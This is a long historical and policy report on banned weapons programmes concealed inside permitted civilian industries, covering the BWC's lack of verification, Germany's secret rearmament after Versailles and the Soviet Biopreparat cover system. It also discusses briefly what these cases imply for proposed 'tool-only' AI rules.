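# Covert weapons programmes hidden inside permitted civilian sectors, and what they imply for tool-only AI rules

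## Banned weapons and permitted civilian work

Several states have run banned weapons programmes inside legally permitted industries and research institutes. Germany rebuilt forbidden armed forces after 1919 with the help of civilian firms. The Soviet Union put much of its biological weapons work into Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. Iraq hid biological weapons and uranium enrichment programmes, and South Africa's Project Coast worked through companies that looked private. Accusers have also been wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan over suspected links to chemical weapons that it never substantiated, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over stockpiles that no longer existed.

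The hidden programmes and the false alarms both arose because much of what a weapons programme needs is dual-use, meaning usable for both permitted civilian work and banned weapons work. A fermenter, for example, is a closed tank for growing bacteria or yeast under controlled conditions. Breweries, antibiotic makers and vaccine plants all own fermenters, and the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a warfare agent. An inspector who finds one learns something about what the plant could make but very little about what it does make. Much the same is true of the microbiologists who run the tank, the supplies they buy and the papers they publish. A weapons programme in such a plant can therefore answer most questions with its cover, the civilian purpose it gives for its buildings, staff, purchases or research.

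### Banning by purpose and banning by performance

Lawmakers can draw the line between permitted and banned work by purpose, or they can set a number and ban whatever exceeds it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans biological agents and toxins by purpose and quantity instead of by a fixed list. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire agents or toxins of types and in quantities that cannot be justified by disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

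The advantage is that the ban still applies as technology changes. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair of the Convention's working group drew delegates' attention in August 2026 to recent reports of scientists using artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I does not need to be amended to cover those viruses, whereas a list of banned agents drawn up in 1972 would have missed them.

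To establish a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, an inspector has to show that an agent, in the quantity found, has no peaceful justification. In practice, this means ruling out the explanations that the host state offers. This is harder because the Convention permits "protective" work, so a state may lawfully keep dangerous organisms to test vaccines and detectors. The Convention also sets no quantity above which the justification lapses. The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial, such as whether the output fits a real demand, whether the safety measures fit the declared product, and whether the records agree with one another. Checking this evidence is slow even when nobody is lying. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes ordinary laboratory oversight as largely manual, with inspectors reconciling inventories, access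 logs, equipment records and written procedures that laboratories keep in different systems and formats.

When a rule sets a measurable performance limit, inspectors do not have to determine intent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council let Iraq keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres and banned those with a longer range. To prove a breach, an inspector had to show only that one missile exceeded the limit, using flight data or the dimensions of its engine and tanks.

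Numerical limits also have weaknesses. Work just below the limit is lawful, and it keeps engineers in practice and factories open. A cap on what a machine currently produces may also do little to limit what it could produce. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, but the same centrifuges can enrich it much further. Inspectors can also measure only what they have found, so they cannot test a missile in an undisclosed hangar.

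A treaty can combine a ban based on purpose with numerical thresholds for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals by purpose, and it lists chemicals with tonnages and other thresholds above which a plant must report itself and accept inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans agents by purpose, but it has no such lists, thresholds or inspections.

### A convention without inspectors

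The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. States also exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and biodefence research, but no international body checks these reports. The Convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time staff.

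The negotiators deliberately left out inspections. Britain, which proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, thought verification in the usual sense was impossible because production would look too much like legitimate microbiology. It considered an unverified ban better than none. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and its officials thought such weapons had little military use compared with nuclear ones, so cheating seemed to offer little advantage. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Britain's draft provided for United Nations investigations of alleged use, but the negotiators dropped that provision from the final text.

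Later events undermined the second of these judgements. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, expanded its weapons programme in violation of the treaty. The first judgement, that inspectors could not tell a weapons plant from a civilian one, is a technical claim that states later asked experts to assess.

*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces that effort to 1991, when Iraq's defeat turned its biological programme into an international concern and exposed the lack of verification. The Convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. In September 1993 the group reported on 21 measures and concluded that combinations of them would strengthen the Convention, though some had technical shortcomings.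 This was more hopeful than the British finding of 1968, but the experts did not promise that inspectors would catch a determined violator.

Negotiators then spent 24 sessions, from 1995 to 2001, on a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 the draft still contained more than a thousand pairs of square brackets, which marked disputed wording. The chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. In July 2001 the United States rejected it as ineffective, and the talks collapsed. According to Revill and colleagues, the United States also objected because the government wanted to protect secrets about its biodefence work and the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries feared the theft of commercial information. Other major powers shared some of these concerns, and most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification".

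An industry's willingness to accept inspections matters for any rule that leaves a large lawful sector in place. Nikita Smidovich, a former United Nations weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, says the chemical industry accepted inspections partly out of guilt over its past role in chemical weapons. Biotechnology companies, he says, had no such history and never accepted intrusive routine inspections.

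Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades, until the Convention's members agreed in 2022 to take it up again in a working group. The group covers seven topics and decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can block the result. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. When its December session closed, delegates had reached only page 21 of the chair's 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025). They met again in February and August 2026.

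Even if the Working Group succeeded, there would be no inspectors soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, proposes that states set up another group, open to all members, to develop compliance and verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". This group would consider on-site inspections, remote checks, mandatory declarations, investigations of alleged violations and perhaps a dedicated organisation, and would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Delegates have revised the draft many times since. In August 2026 the chair suggested that the 2027 review conference might put some of the group's decisions into effect at once.

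By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, by the secretariat's count in CBW Events. The figure overstates progress because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until states adopt the whole text, and some of the hardest questions remain unresolved: the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting of member states, and trade sanctions. On verification, the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding", and the Dutch diplomat who led the small-group talks called this one of the main difficulties.

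He did secure a compromise on what the further group should discuss. According to an automatic transcript of the 21 August meeting, which the United Nations warns is not an official record, he explained that the new paragraphs follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. If this process eventually produces inspectors, they will probably work under the purpose test and the burden of proof that comes with it.

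The last session on the calendar of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lasts five working days, from 7 to 11 December 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, reports real progress in August but leaves open whether it was enough. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

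It is hard to say how much harm the lack of inspections has done. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. He may well be right about the known cases, but a treaty without inspectors produces little evidence about whether there are others.

### Four forms of concealment

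States have hidden banned work in permitted sectors in four main ways, and one programme may use several of them at once.

The simplest cover is a working civilian plant with a second purpose. The plant makes a real product for real customers, and the banned work occupies part of the building or part of the year, or exists only as a plan to convert the plant in wartime. The civilian claim is true but incomplete, so an inspector who checks it will confirm it. To suspect the plant, an inspector has to notice something the civilian business does not explain, such as surplus capacity or military guards.

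A state may instead build a plant for its weapons programme and invent a civilian purpose as cover, either afterwards or at the same time. Such a plant may look more convincing than an old factory with odd extra rooms, but its managers have to show that a business that barely exists has a market, customers and a usable product. Inspectors can check each of these without finding a weapon.

A front company looks like a private commercial firm, but a secret state programme funds and directs it. Foreign suppliers who would refuse an army may sell to it, and scientists who would avoid a military laboratory may take a job there. The building may contain only what a genuine private laboratory would have, so the useful evidence tends to be in accounts, share registers and the directors' careers. Auditors and prosecutors may be better placed than weapons inspectors to find it.

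In the remaining form, a state runs an undeclared site alongside one it has reported to inspectors. Everything at the declared site may be in order, while the banned work goes on in another building or another town, often with the same scientists. Inspectors will not find that work by examining the declared site, however carefully they do it. They need information about where else to look and the right to go there. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another state's request, exists for this purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

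### Four dates and the detection lag

Accounts of secret programmes often give the number of years one "went undetected" without defining detection, which could mean anything from a rumour in an intelligence file to a signed confession. This report uses four dates for each case to keep these kinds of evidence separate.

- Start: the year in which the state began the banned programme or set up the organisation that hid it.
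- First suspicion: the year in which an outsider, such as a foreign government, an inspector or a journalist, first recorded a specific suspicion about it.
- Confirmation: the year in which outsiders obtained proof that did not rest on one source's word, for instance an admission by the state, authentic documents or physical evidence.
- End: the year in which the banned work stopped, or in which the state stopped hiding it.

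The detection lag is the time between a programme's start and its confirmation. Suppose a programme begins in 1970, a foreign intelligence report mentions it in 1976, and a government admits to it in 1985. The detection lag is 15 years. Outsiders notice nothing for the first six years, then suspect the programme for nine more without being able to prove it. More satellites or informers might shorten the first period. Shortening the second requires access and governments willing to act on what they learn. Revill and colleagues similarly argue that, under the Convention, even the best investigative techniques are of little use without a clear and accepted procedure for invoking them.

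Estimates of detection lag are uncertain because historians usually learn a programme's starting date from the state's own papers or from former staff, and the dates can differ by several years. The record also includes only programmes that somebody eventually exposed, so an average lag drawn from it is probably too short. A false accusation has no detection lag because no programme ever started, so the useful measure is how long the error went uncorrected.

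### The tool-only rule for AI

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence now draw a similar line between permitted and banned work. Tool AI is AI that serves people's tasks without combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability. A tool-only rule is a law or treaty that permits tool AI and bans systems that combine all three. Such a rule would leave a large lawful industry in place, with many of the same chips, data centres and engineers that a banned system would need. Advocates cite the weapons treaties because states renounced a whole class of technology and kept their vaccine plants and chemical works. Critics cite the same history because some of those states then used the permitted sector as cover. Anyone applying a tool-only rule would also have to choose between performance and purpose, judging a system either by what it can do or by what its owner intends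 to do with it. How far the precedents support either side depends on how long the covert programmes stayed hidden and how they were exposed.

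## Germany under the Versailles Treaty, 1919–1935

Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War is the earliest of the five programmes. For its first seven years, Allied inspectors were in the country and had the right to go anywhere.

### What the treaty banned and what it left legal

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. Article 171 also forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, armoured cars and tanks, according to *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* in the annotated treaty text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Article 168 confined arms production to factories that the Allies had approved.

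Germany gave up a great many weapons. The same annotations include a list of them from a speech Hitler gave in March 1935, with 15,714 fighters and bombers, 59 tanks and about six million guns and carbines. Hitler announced conscription that day and wanted to show that Germany had complied with the treaty, so the figures may be too high.

Most of the industry behind these weapons stayed legal. Germany kept its steelworks, its lorry and tractor makers, and the largest chemical industry in Europe. It was also allowed civil aviation, but Article 201 first banned the manufacture and import of all aircraft and aircraft engines for six months. The ban lasted until May 1922. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, the Allies would not lift it until Germany had handed over its military aircraft, and they did not accept that this had happened until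 February 1922. Some manufacturers kept building during the ban. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a history written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reports that inspectors found 57 unauthorised civil aircraft, finished or under construction, in four factories.

### The aircraft limits of 1922

Before the factories reopened, the Allies needed a way to tell civil aircraft from military ones, because an aeroplane that could carry passengers a long way could carry bombs just as far. The Allies wrote nine rules based on construction and performance, and Germany accepted them in May 1922.

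According to a July 1922 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, a French minister told the press that an aeroplane counted as military if it could climb to 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres an hour or carry more than 600 kilograms. It also counted as military if it could fly without a pilot, could take military fittings or held more than a set amount of fuel. The fuel limit in effect restricted range. A 1923 ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, also lists engine power. The speed limit kept new German aircraft slower than the best fighters of 1918.

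The nine rules limited aircraft performance, as a cap on computing power would limit AI, and they soon became outdated. In March 1924 Germany asked for a revision because aviation had advanced, and the Allied experts agreed unanimously after hearing the German experts. In June 1925 the Allies raised the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour at an altitude of 2,000 metres, and the load limit to 900 kilograms including the crew, as the British foreign secretary told Parliament in Hansard's *German aviation restrictions*. Keeping the load limit at 600 kilograms would have held back ordinary commercial flying, but raising it let German factories build aircraft that the original rules had classed as military.

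A director of the German aircraft makers' association had foreseen part of this difficulty. According to another July 1922 report in Papers Past, he argued that there was not yet a clear line between military and civil aircraft and that the rules would stop important experiments in safe flying. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the Allied experts later conceded part of his argument.

Inside Germany, designers worked within the limits, which did not cover materials or methods of construction, so Junkers, the leading manufacturer, could keep improving its all-metal airframes. The rules applied to German territory and not to German firms, so manufacturers went abroad to build faster or heavier aircraft. Junkers built aircraft in Sweden, Dornier in Italy and Rohrbach in Denmark. Junkers' Swedish subsidiary turned one of the firm's three-engined airliners into a bomber. Rohrbach openly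 advertised military aircraft from its Copenhagen branch, and Allied officers learned of this from the firm's catalogue, according to Burns and Urquidi.

The Allies gave up the limits in 1926, largely because they wanted their airlines to fly freely over Germany again. The treaty had given them that right only until the start of 1923. That April, during the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany decreed that foreign commercial flights needed special authorisation. It confiscated 14 French aircraft under the decree, according to the Office of the Historian's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. Germany lies across many of the direct routes between western and eastern Europe, and one British member of parliament called access to its airspace one of the greatest difficulties facing European commercial aviation.

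Relations improved after the Locarno agreements of October 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. On 22 May 1926 France and Germany signed an air navigation convention, and on the same day the Allies agreed to abolish the technical restrictions. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force. For six years, no more than 36 members of the army and navy and 50 police officers could hold pilot's licences. Germany also had to keep lists of its aircraft factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations for the League of Nations.

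The Allies had replaced limits that an inspector could measure with a ban that depended mostly on intended use. Even the cap of 36 military pilots left a large loophole, because an ex-officer who flew for an airline counted as a civilian. Reuters' *An Air-Service Question* reported in April 1926 that Germany wanted former air force officers to be free to work in commercial aviation.

### Gliders, airliners and tractors

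Much of the cover was real civilian activity. The treaty did not mention gliders, and from 1920 enthusiasts held yearly contests on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in central Germany. Most of them simply wanted to fly, but gliding clubs gave many future air force pilots their first lessons.

Commercial flying schools trained airline pilots, and the defence ministry secretly paid for military courses alongside this training. In January 1926 the government backed a merger of the two main airlines into Luft Hansa, in which the state held a large share. While carrying passengers, its crews gained experience of flying at night and in bad weather, which bomber crews would also need. Erhard Milch, one of its directors, helped build the new air force after 1933.

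The German army hid its work on armoured vehicles in the motor trade and called its first tank prototypes "tractors". Burns and Urquidi summarise a January 1930 memorandum by General Milne, the head of the British army, who had learned that German troops were using real tractors as light tanks in exercises. Milne also reported that the defence ministry had bought or made working agreements with haulage firms throughout Germany, and was secretly subsidising the motor industry.

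Around 1922 the German navy began to subsidise a front company in The Hague, a design office called the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which kept up German expertise in submarine construction. Burns and Urquidi doubt that this broke the treaty, since a private firm did the work outside Germany.

The German army could not disguise armed fighters, moving tanks or gas trials as civilian activity at home, so it turned to Soviet Russia. In March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract with Junkers to build aircraft there, and the firm set up a factory at Fili, near Moscow. German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from 1925. The army later tested gas at Tomka, near the Volga, and opened a tank school, Kama, near Kazan in 1929. The last of these sites closed in 1933, after Hitler came to power.

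General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wrote in September 1922 that the government must not take part in the negotiations with the Soviets or even officially know of them. But the historian Hans Gatzke, whom Burns and Urquidi quote, found that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least in general terms about the army's secret work.

### What the inspectors found

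The Allies set up three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, the navy and the air force. The Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* sets out their powers, which went further than those of most later inspectors. The commissions could visit any place in Germany as often as they wished and demand any documents they thought necessary. They could not punish anyone, and when they found a violation or were denied access, they had to report it to the Allied governments, which then had to agree on a response.

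The Military Commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men for the whole country. General J. H. Morgan, one of its British members, thought this far too few. He also found it hard to define the "war material" that the treaty required Germany to surrender, and asked whether it included a field kitchen or a lorry. His colleague General Francis Bingham reported that the machines for making sporting and military rifles were practically the same. Factories that made nitrogen compounds could supply farmers or gunpowder works.

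Obstruction usually meant delay. The treaty required Germany to attach liaison officers to the commissions. Some said they needed higher authority to answer a question, or failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the Naval Commission complained that the destruction of war material had almost stopped. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in autumn 1922, though Bingham described these incidents as exceptional and thought the work as a whole went smoothly.

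Even so, the inspectors found a good deal. In 1920 they caught the Krupp works at Essen making 77-millimetre guns. In 1923 and 1924 they discovered that the army had revived its General Staff, which the treaty had abolished, by spreading its functions over several offices.

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had defaulted on reparations. Germany then refused to admit French or Belgian arms inspectors, and the British would not continue without them. The attempt to enforce reparations thus stopped most arms inspections for nearly two years.

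The inspectors returned in September 1924 and made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found new violations, and most of those they had listed in 1922 remained. The army was training short-term recruits, and many arms factories had not converted to civilian production. In June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of 13 violations with several dozen specific charges.

The Allies' one strong means of pressure was their occupation of the Rhineland. They were due to leave its northern zone in January 1925 but stayed because of the inspectors' findings. That November they decided to leave, although they still disagreed with Germany about the General Staff, the police and secret military associations. The last troops left the zone in January 1926.

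During 1926 the inspectors discovered that Germany was modernising its eastern fortifications, and they renewed their complaints about short-term enlistment and arms exports. Britain, however, was impatient to end the inspections. On 11 December the governments announced that the Military Commission would leave on 31 January 1927, and it did. The Allies wanted 88 of the fortification works demolished, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28.

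### How the secret came out

The Soviet collaboration became public on 3 December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported that Junkers had built an aircraft factory in the Soviet Union for the German army and that ships had brought Soviet-made shells to Germany. Some of the information came from Junkers, which had lost money on the factory and was in dispute with the defence ministry. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had led the government in 1919, attacked the army's Soviet dealings in the Reichstag, the German parliament, amid uproar. The government lost a vote of confidence the next day.

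The Allied governments announced that they would withdraw the inspectors eight days after the *Guardian*'s first report and five days before Scheidemann's speech. They did not reverse the decision. The flying school at Lipetsk stayed open, and the tank school at Kama opened more than two years after the scandal.

In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a left-wing Berlin weekly, published a pseudonymous article by Walter Kreiser on secret military aviation. Kreiser described military units hidden in a civilian aviation test centre and in Luft Hansa, and hinted that some of the aircraft were outside Germany. Some of his material came from the records of a Reichstag committee. Prosecutors charged him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets. In November 1931 the supreme court in Leipzig tried them behind closed doors and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled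 to France. Ossietzky served seven months before an amnesty freed him, and he later won the Nobel Peace Prize while the Nazis held him prisoner.

The government officially had no military aviation to keep secret, so the verdict came close to confirming that it did. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, noticed the same contradiction in another case. In his report for 1931, which Burns and Urquidi describe, he wrote that a German court had jailed a Polish journalist for spying on a rally of the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league that the government always said had no military significance.

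The detection lag varied across the programme. In 1920 inspectors recorded their first suspicions of hidden weapons and found physical evidence of illegal production. The collaboration with the Soviet Union began in 1921 or 1922 and came to light in December 1926, a lag of four or five years. Germany stopped hiding its rearmament in March 1935.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

Burns and Urquidi argue that the Allies generally knew what Germany was doing and failed to act on it. They conclude that no important evasion escaped notice between 1923 and 1927, even if the details did. They judge that military attachés and ordinary intelligence worked as well after 1927 as resident inspectors had before. Milne's memorandum, written three years after the inspectors left, covers eight kinds of violation, including the revived General Staff, gas training and arms production by foreign firms.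 Marshall-Cornwall described dummy anti-tank guns in which only the barrel and a few other parts were wooden, and knew that the Soviet collaboration was continuing.

Other writers give the German army more credit for secrecy. John Wheeler-Bennett, a British historian of the German army, wrote that Seeckt had evaded the disarmament clauses with "staggering success". Burns and Urquidi themselves list four activities that the inspectors missed in the first years: the Soviet collaboration, support for illegal armed groups, secret economic preparations and the survival of the General Staff. They also concede that their evidence is mostly captured German documents, and that people who break treaties may not write down what they do.

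Their claim about the years 1923 to 1927 therefore seems too strong. The Soviet collaboration was important, and journalists and politicians exposed it, helped by an aggrieved contractor. Inspectors visiting factories in Germany could not have found Lipetsk.

The hidden forces were still small. According to the historian Francis Carsten, whose figures Burns and Urquidi cite, the army in 1931 had ten tanks, 15 fighters, 29 reconnaissance aircraft and 26 night bombers. In March 1933 it had enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Berenice Carroll, who studied the army's mobilisation plans, found no significant acceleration after the inspectors left. She suggests that domestic law, public support for disarmament and the fear of sanctions also held rearmament back. But counts of tanks and aircraft leave out trained crews and tested designs, which mattered more to officers planning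 a later expansion. Milne recognised this when he wrote that their main interest lay in the future.

The evidence for a failure to act is strongest for the period after Hitler took power. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but the Foreign Office put off a reply for months to protect the disarmament talks in Geneva. When France prepared to take the evidence to the League of Nations, Britain warned in January 1934 that this would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the matter.

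One of Britain's reasons complicates the distinction between detecting and acting. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the French that his government's information came from secret sources and would not support public charges. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies lacked an agency that could produce proof openly and officially. The Control Commission had done this until 1927. The Allies may have lost little knowledge when it was removed, but they could no longer easily use what they knew. Still, they had the commission's official findings in 1925 and 1926 and withdrew anyway, so better proof would probably not have been enough.

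French intelligence also overestimated German strength, often by counting the Nazi party's paramilitary groups as soldiers. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany already had 840,000 trained men, but the German army had about 170,000 by the end of that summer. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realise how much stronger they still were.

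In March 1935 Hitler stopped hiding Germany's rearmament. He announced the existence of the air force on 9 March and an army of 36 divisions a week later. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect ended the Versailles Treaty's limits on the German fleet.

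## Biopreparat and the Soviet biological programme, 1973–1992

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme by secret decree in 1928, while it was hosting the German army's poison gas tests near the Volga. Military institutes ran the programme for more than four decades. In the early 1970s the government rebuilt it on a far larger scale and put much of the new work into Biopreparat, a state organisation that officially developed and made medicines, vaccines and other microbiological products.

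Unlike Germany, which had to hide its weapons from several hundred resident inspectors, the Soviet Union faced no inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its cover had to mislead foreign intelligence services, which could observe only from a distance, as well as local officials and most of the institutes' own staff.

### The decisions of 1971 to 1974

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, and its generals had lost some of their interest in biological weapons, according to Amy Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). Smithson visited 16 of the programme's sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had the secret police as an ally, had crippled Soviet biology for decades.

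In 1971 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and three colleagues sent a memorandum to the Central Committee, the Communist Party's governing body, arguing that molecular biology could produce weapons that the older method of selecting natural strains could not. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, the scientists mainly wanted money for research in molecular genetics. By Smithson's account, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a classified decree that same year to start the modern programme. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, dates the decision to 1971–1972.

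Soviet diplomats were meanwhile negotiating the treaty that would ban this work. The Soviet government opposed a separate biological treaty until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the ban on research in Britain's draft, so Article I prohibits development and later stages but not research. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972.

Also in 1972, the government set up a secret council under the Academy of Sciences to supervise the weapons work. In 1973 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a second decree, which ordered the creation of Biopreparat to carry out the council's decisions. The administration of the microbiological industry formally established the organisation in April 1974, so some accounts date Biopreparat to the 1973 decree and others to 1974. In February 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the Convention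 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

Historians know less about why the Soviet leaders took this risk. Yuri Kalinin, who directed Biopreparat, said the leadership saw biological weapons as a surprise advantage at a tiny fraction of the cost of other arms. The United States had also ended its programme in 1969, which gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead.

American deception may have played a part, though the evidence is weak. In the late 1960s the United States fed Moscow false information implying that it had a secret biological programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their 2012 book. But researchers have found no mention of the deception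 in the available papers of the Politburo, the Party's top committee, and none of the Soviet programme's former staff whom they questioned had heard of it.

### How the cover worked

Many of Biopreparat's roughly 40 institutes and plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale in the Soviet Union and abroad. Civilian work made up 15 per cent of the total, according to the University of Maryland slides, and this was enough to explain the buildings and jobs to people who lived nearby.

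Biopreparat had to hide only where its money and orders came from. It did not have to look private, as a front company would, because every Soviet drug maker belonged to the state. Officially it answered to the civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. The directorate also ran the military's own biological weapons institutes. Party documents referred to biological weapons as "special problems".

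The government prepared a cover story, known as a "legend", for each secret activity. The usual legend was civilian research. If people noticed that an institute's work was secret or dangerous, officials said it was developing defences against biological attack. Defensive work was lawful, and it explained things that a vaccine business could not, such as the guards and the refusal to answer questions. Zilinskas writes that a regional official who became curious about a local institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret.

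The defensive legend was convincing because the Soviet Union did have a large biodefence programme, code-named Problem 5. The Ministry of Health's network of anti-plague institutes led it alongside its ordinary work of tracking dangerous natural diseases. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because they used it as cover, but the Problem 5 scientists, except possibly some directors, did not know about the weapons programme. They still helped it, because they had orders to report especially virulent strains they found in nature to Biopreparat and the military.

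Smithson describes four levels of access to the secret:

- Most newcomers took what looked like ordinary research jobs, and nobody told them about weapons.
- At the second level, scientists learned that they were in a secret programme, but their superiors said that its only purpose was to defend against American weapons.
- At the third, they learned that the work was offensive and heard about some of the weapons.
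- At the fourth, they received details of particular weapons projects and some of the connections between them.

The University of Maryland slides list only three levels (civilian, defensive and offensive), apparently because they group together everyone who knew the work was offensive. Very few people did. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know. If foreign inspectors had interviewed the staff, most could have denied working on weapons without knowingly lying.

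Many had their suspicions, however. Igor Domaradskij, a senior figure in the programme, later said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. New recruits found it odd that they could not talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and noticed unusual security around nearby buildings.

Weapons scientists lived in remote closed towns that did not appear on maps. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments in every institute, and only a few of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the Convention. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, announced that the Convention had entered into force but did not print Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Scientists at the military institutes did learn of the treaty, but their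 superiors told them that the United States was violating it.

Many scientists objected privately but feared what would happen if they resigned. Unlike the German army's critics in the 1920s, they had no free press or parliament to turn to, and no senior member of the programme defected until 1989.

### Reserve plants and disputed numbers

Some sites made biological agents continuously. Others, including plants at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza, were kept in reserve to begin or expand production in a war. Officials periodically tested whether these plants could switch to weapons production at short notice. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one building held ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each.

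In peacetime a reserve plant may contain nothing illegal except the plans for converting it. An inspector could ask why a vaccine maker needed so much capacity, but Soviet planners often built factories with little regard for demand, so even a vastly oversized plant had an innocent explanation.

Smithson estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities. About 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, about 15,000 for the 15th Directorate, and some 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which developed weapons against crops and livestock. Her figures rely heavily on the 1999 memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. Alibek was one of the few people who could see the whole programme, so his numbers are valuable but hard to check.

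US agencies accepted much of what Alibek told them, but the CIA and the Department of Defense concluded that he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make, or did make, in a year. Smithson gives the yearly output as about 20 tonnes of liquid smallpox and two tonnes of plague. She reports the agencies' doubts but adds that Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk were astonished by its capacity. Their visits confirmed that the plant was very large but did not establish how much it or any other plant made.

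Alibek also wrote that the military had assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18, an intercontinental missile with several warheads, and Smithson repeats the claim. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject it because they found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. According to the University of Maryland slides, Alibek did not mention it when American officials first debriefed him. His account of how Biopreparat was organised is better supported, since Pasechnik, Domaradskij and other insiders described it in much the same way.

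### What Western governments saw

In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable and could harm the Soviet population. It believed the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate with biological weapons, and expected political considerations to weigh heavily against using them first. This assessment informed President Nixon's decision that November to give up American biological weapons.

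Smithson's description of the estimate as "far off the mark" seems too harsh for 1969, since she also writes that Soviet generals had lost interest by then. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Ministry of Defence was unenthusiastic even about the new programme. The estimate became badly wrong within two years, when the Soviet leadership approved Ovchinnikov's proposals, and Western governments did not learn of the approval for a long time. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme as "meager and often of dubious value" for 1970 to 1979, and only a little better for the 1980s.

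The earliest public warning came in September 1975, six months after the Convention entered into force, when William Beecher reported in the *Boston Globe* that American satellites had photographed new or enlarged Soviet plants that analysts suspected of making biological weapons. Satellite photographs can show a plant's tall chimneys or guarded fences, but not what is growing in its fermenters.

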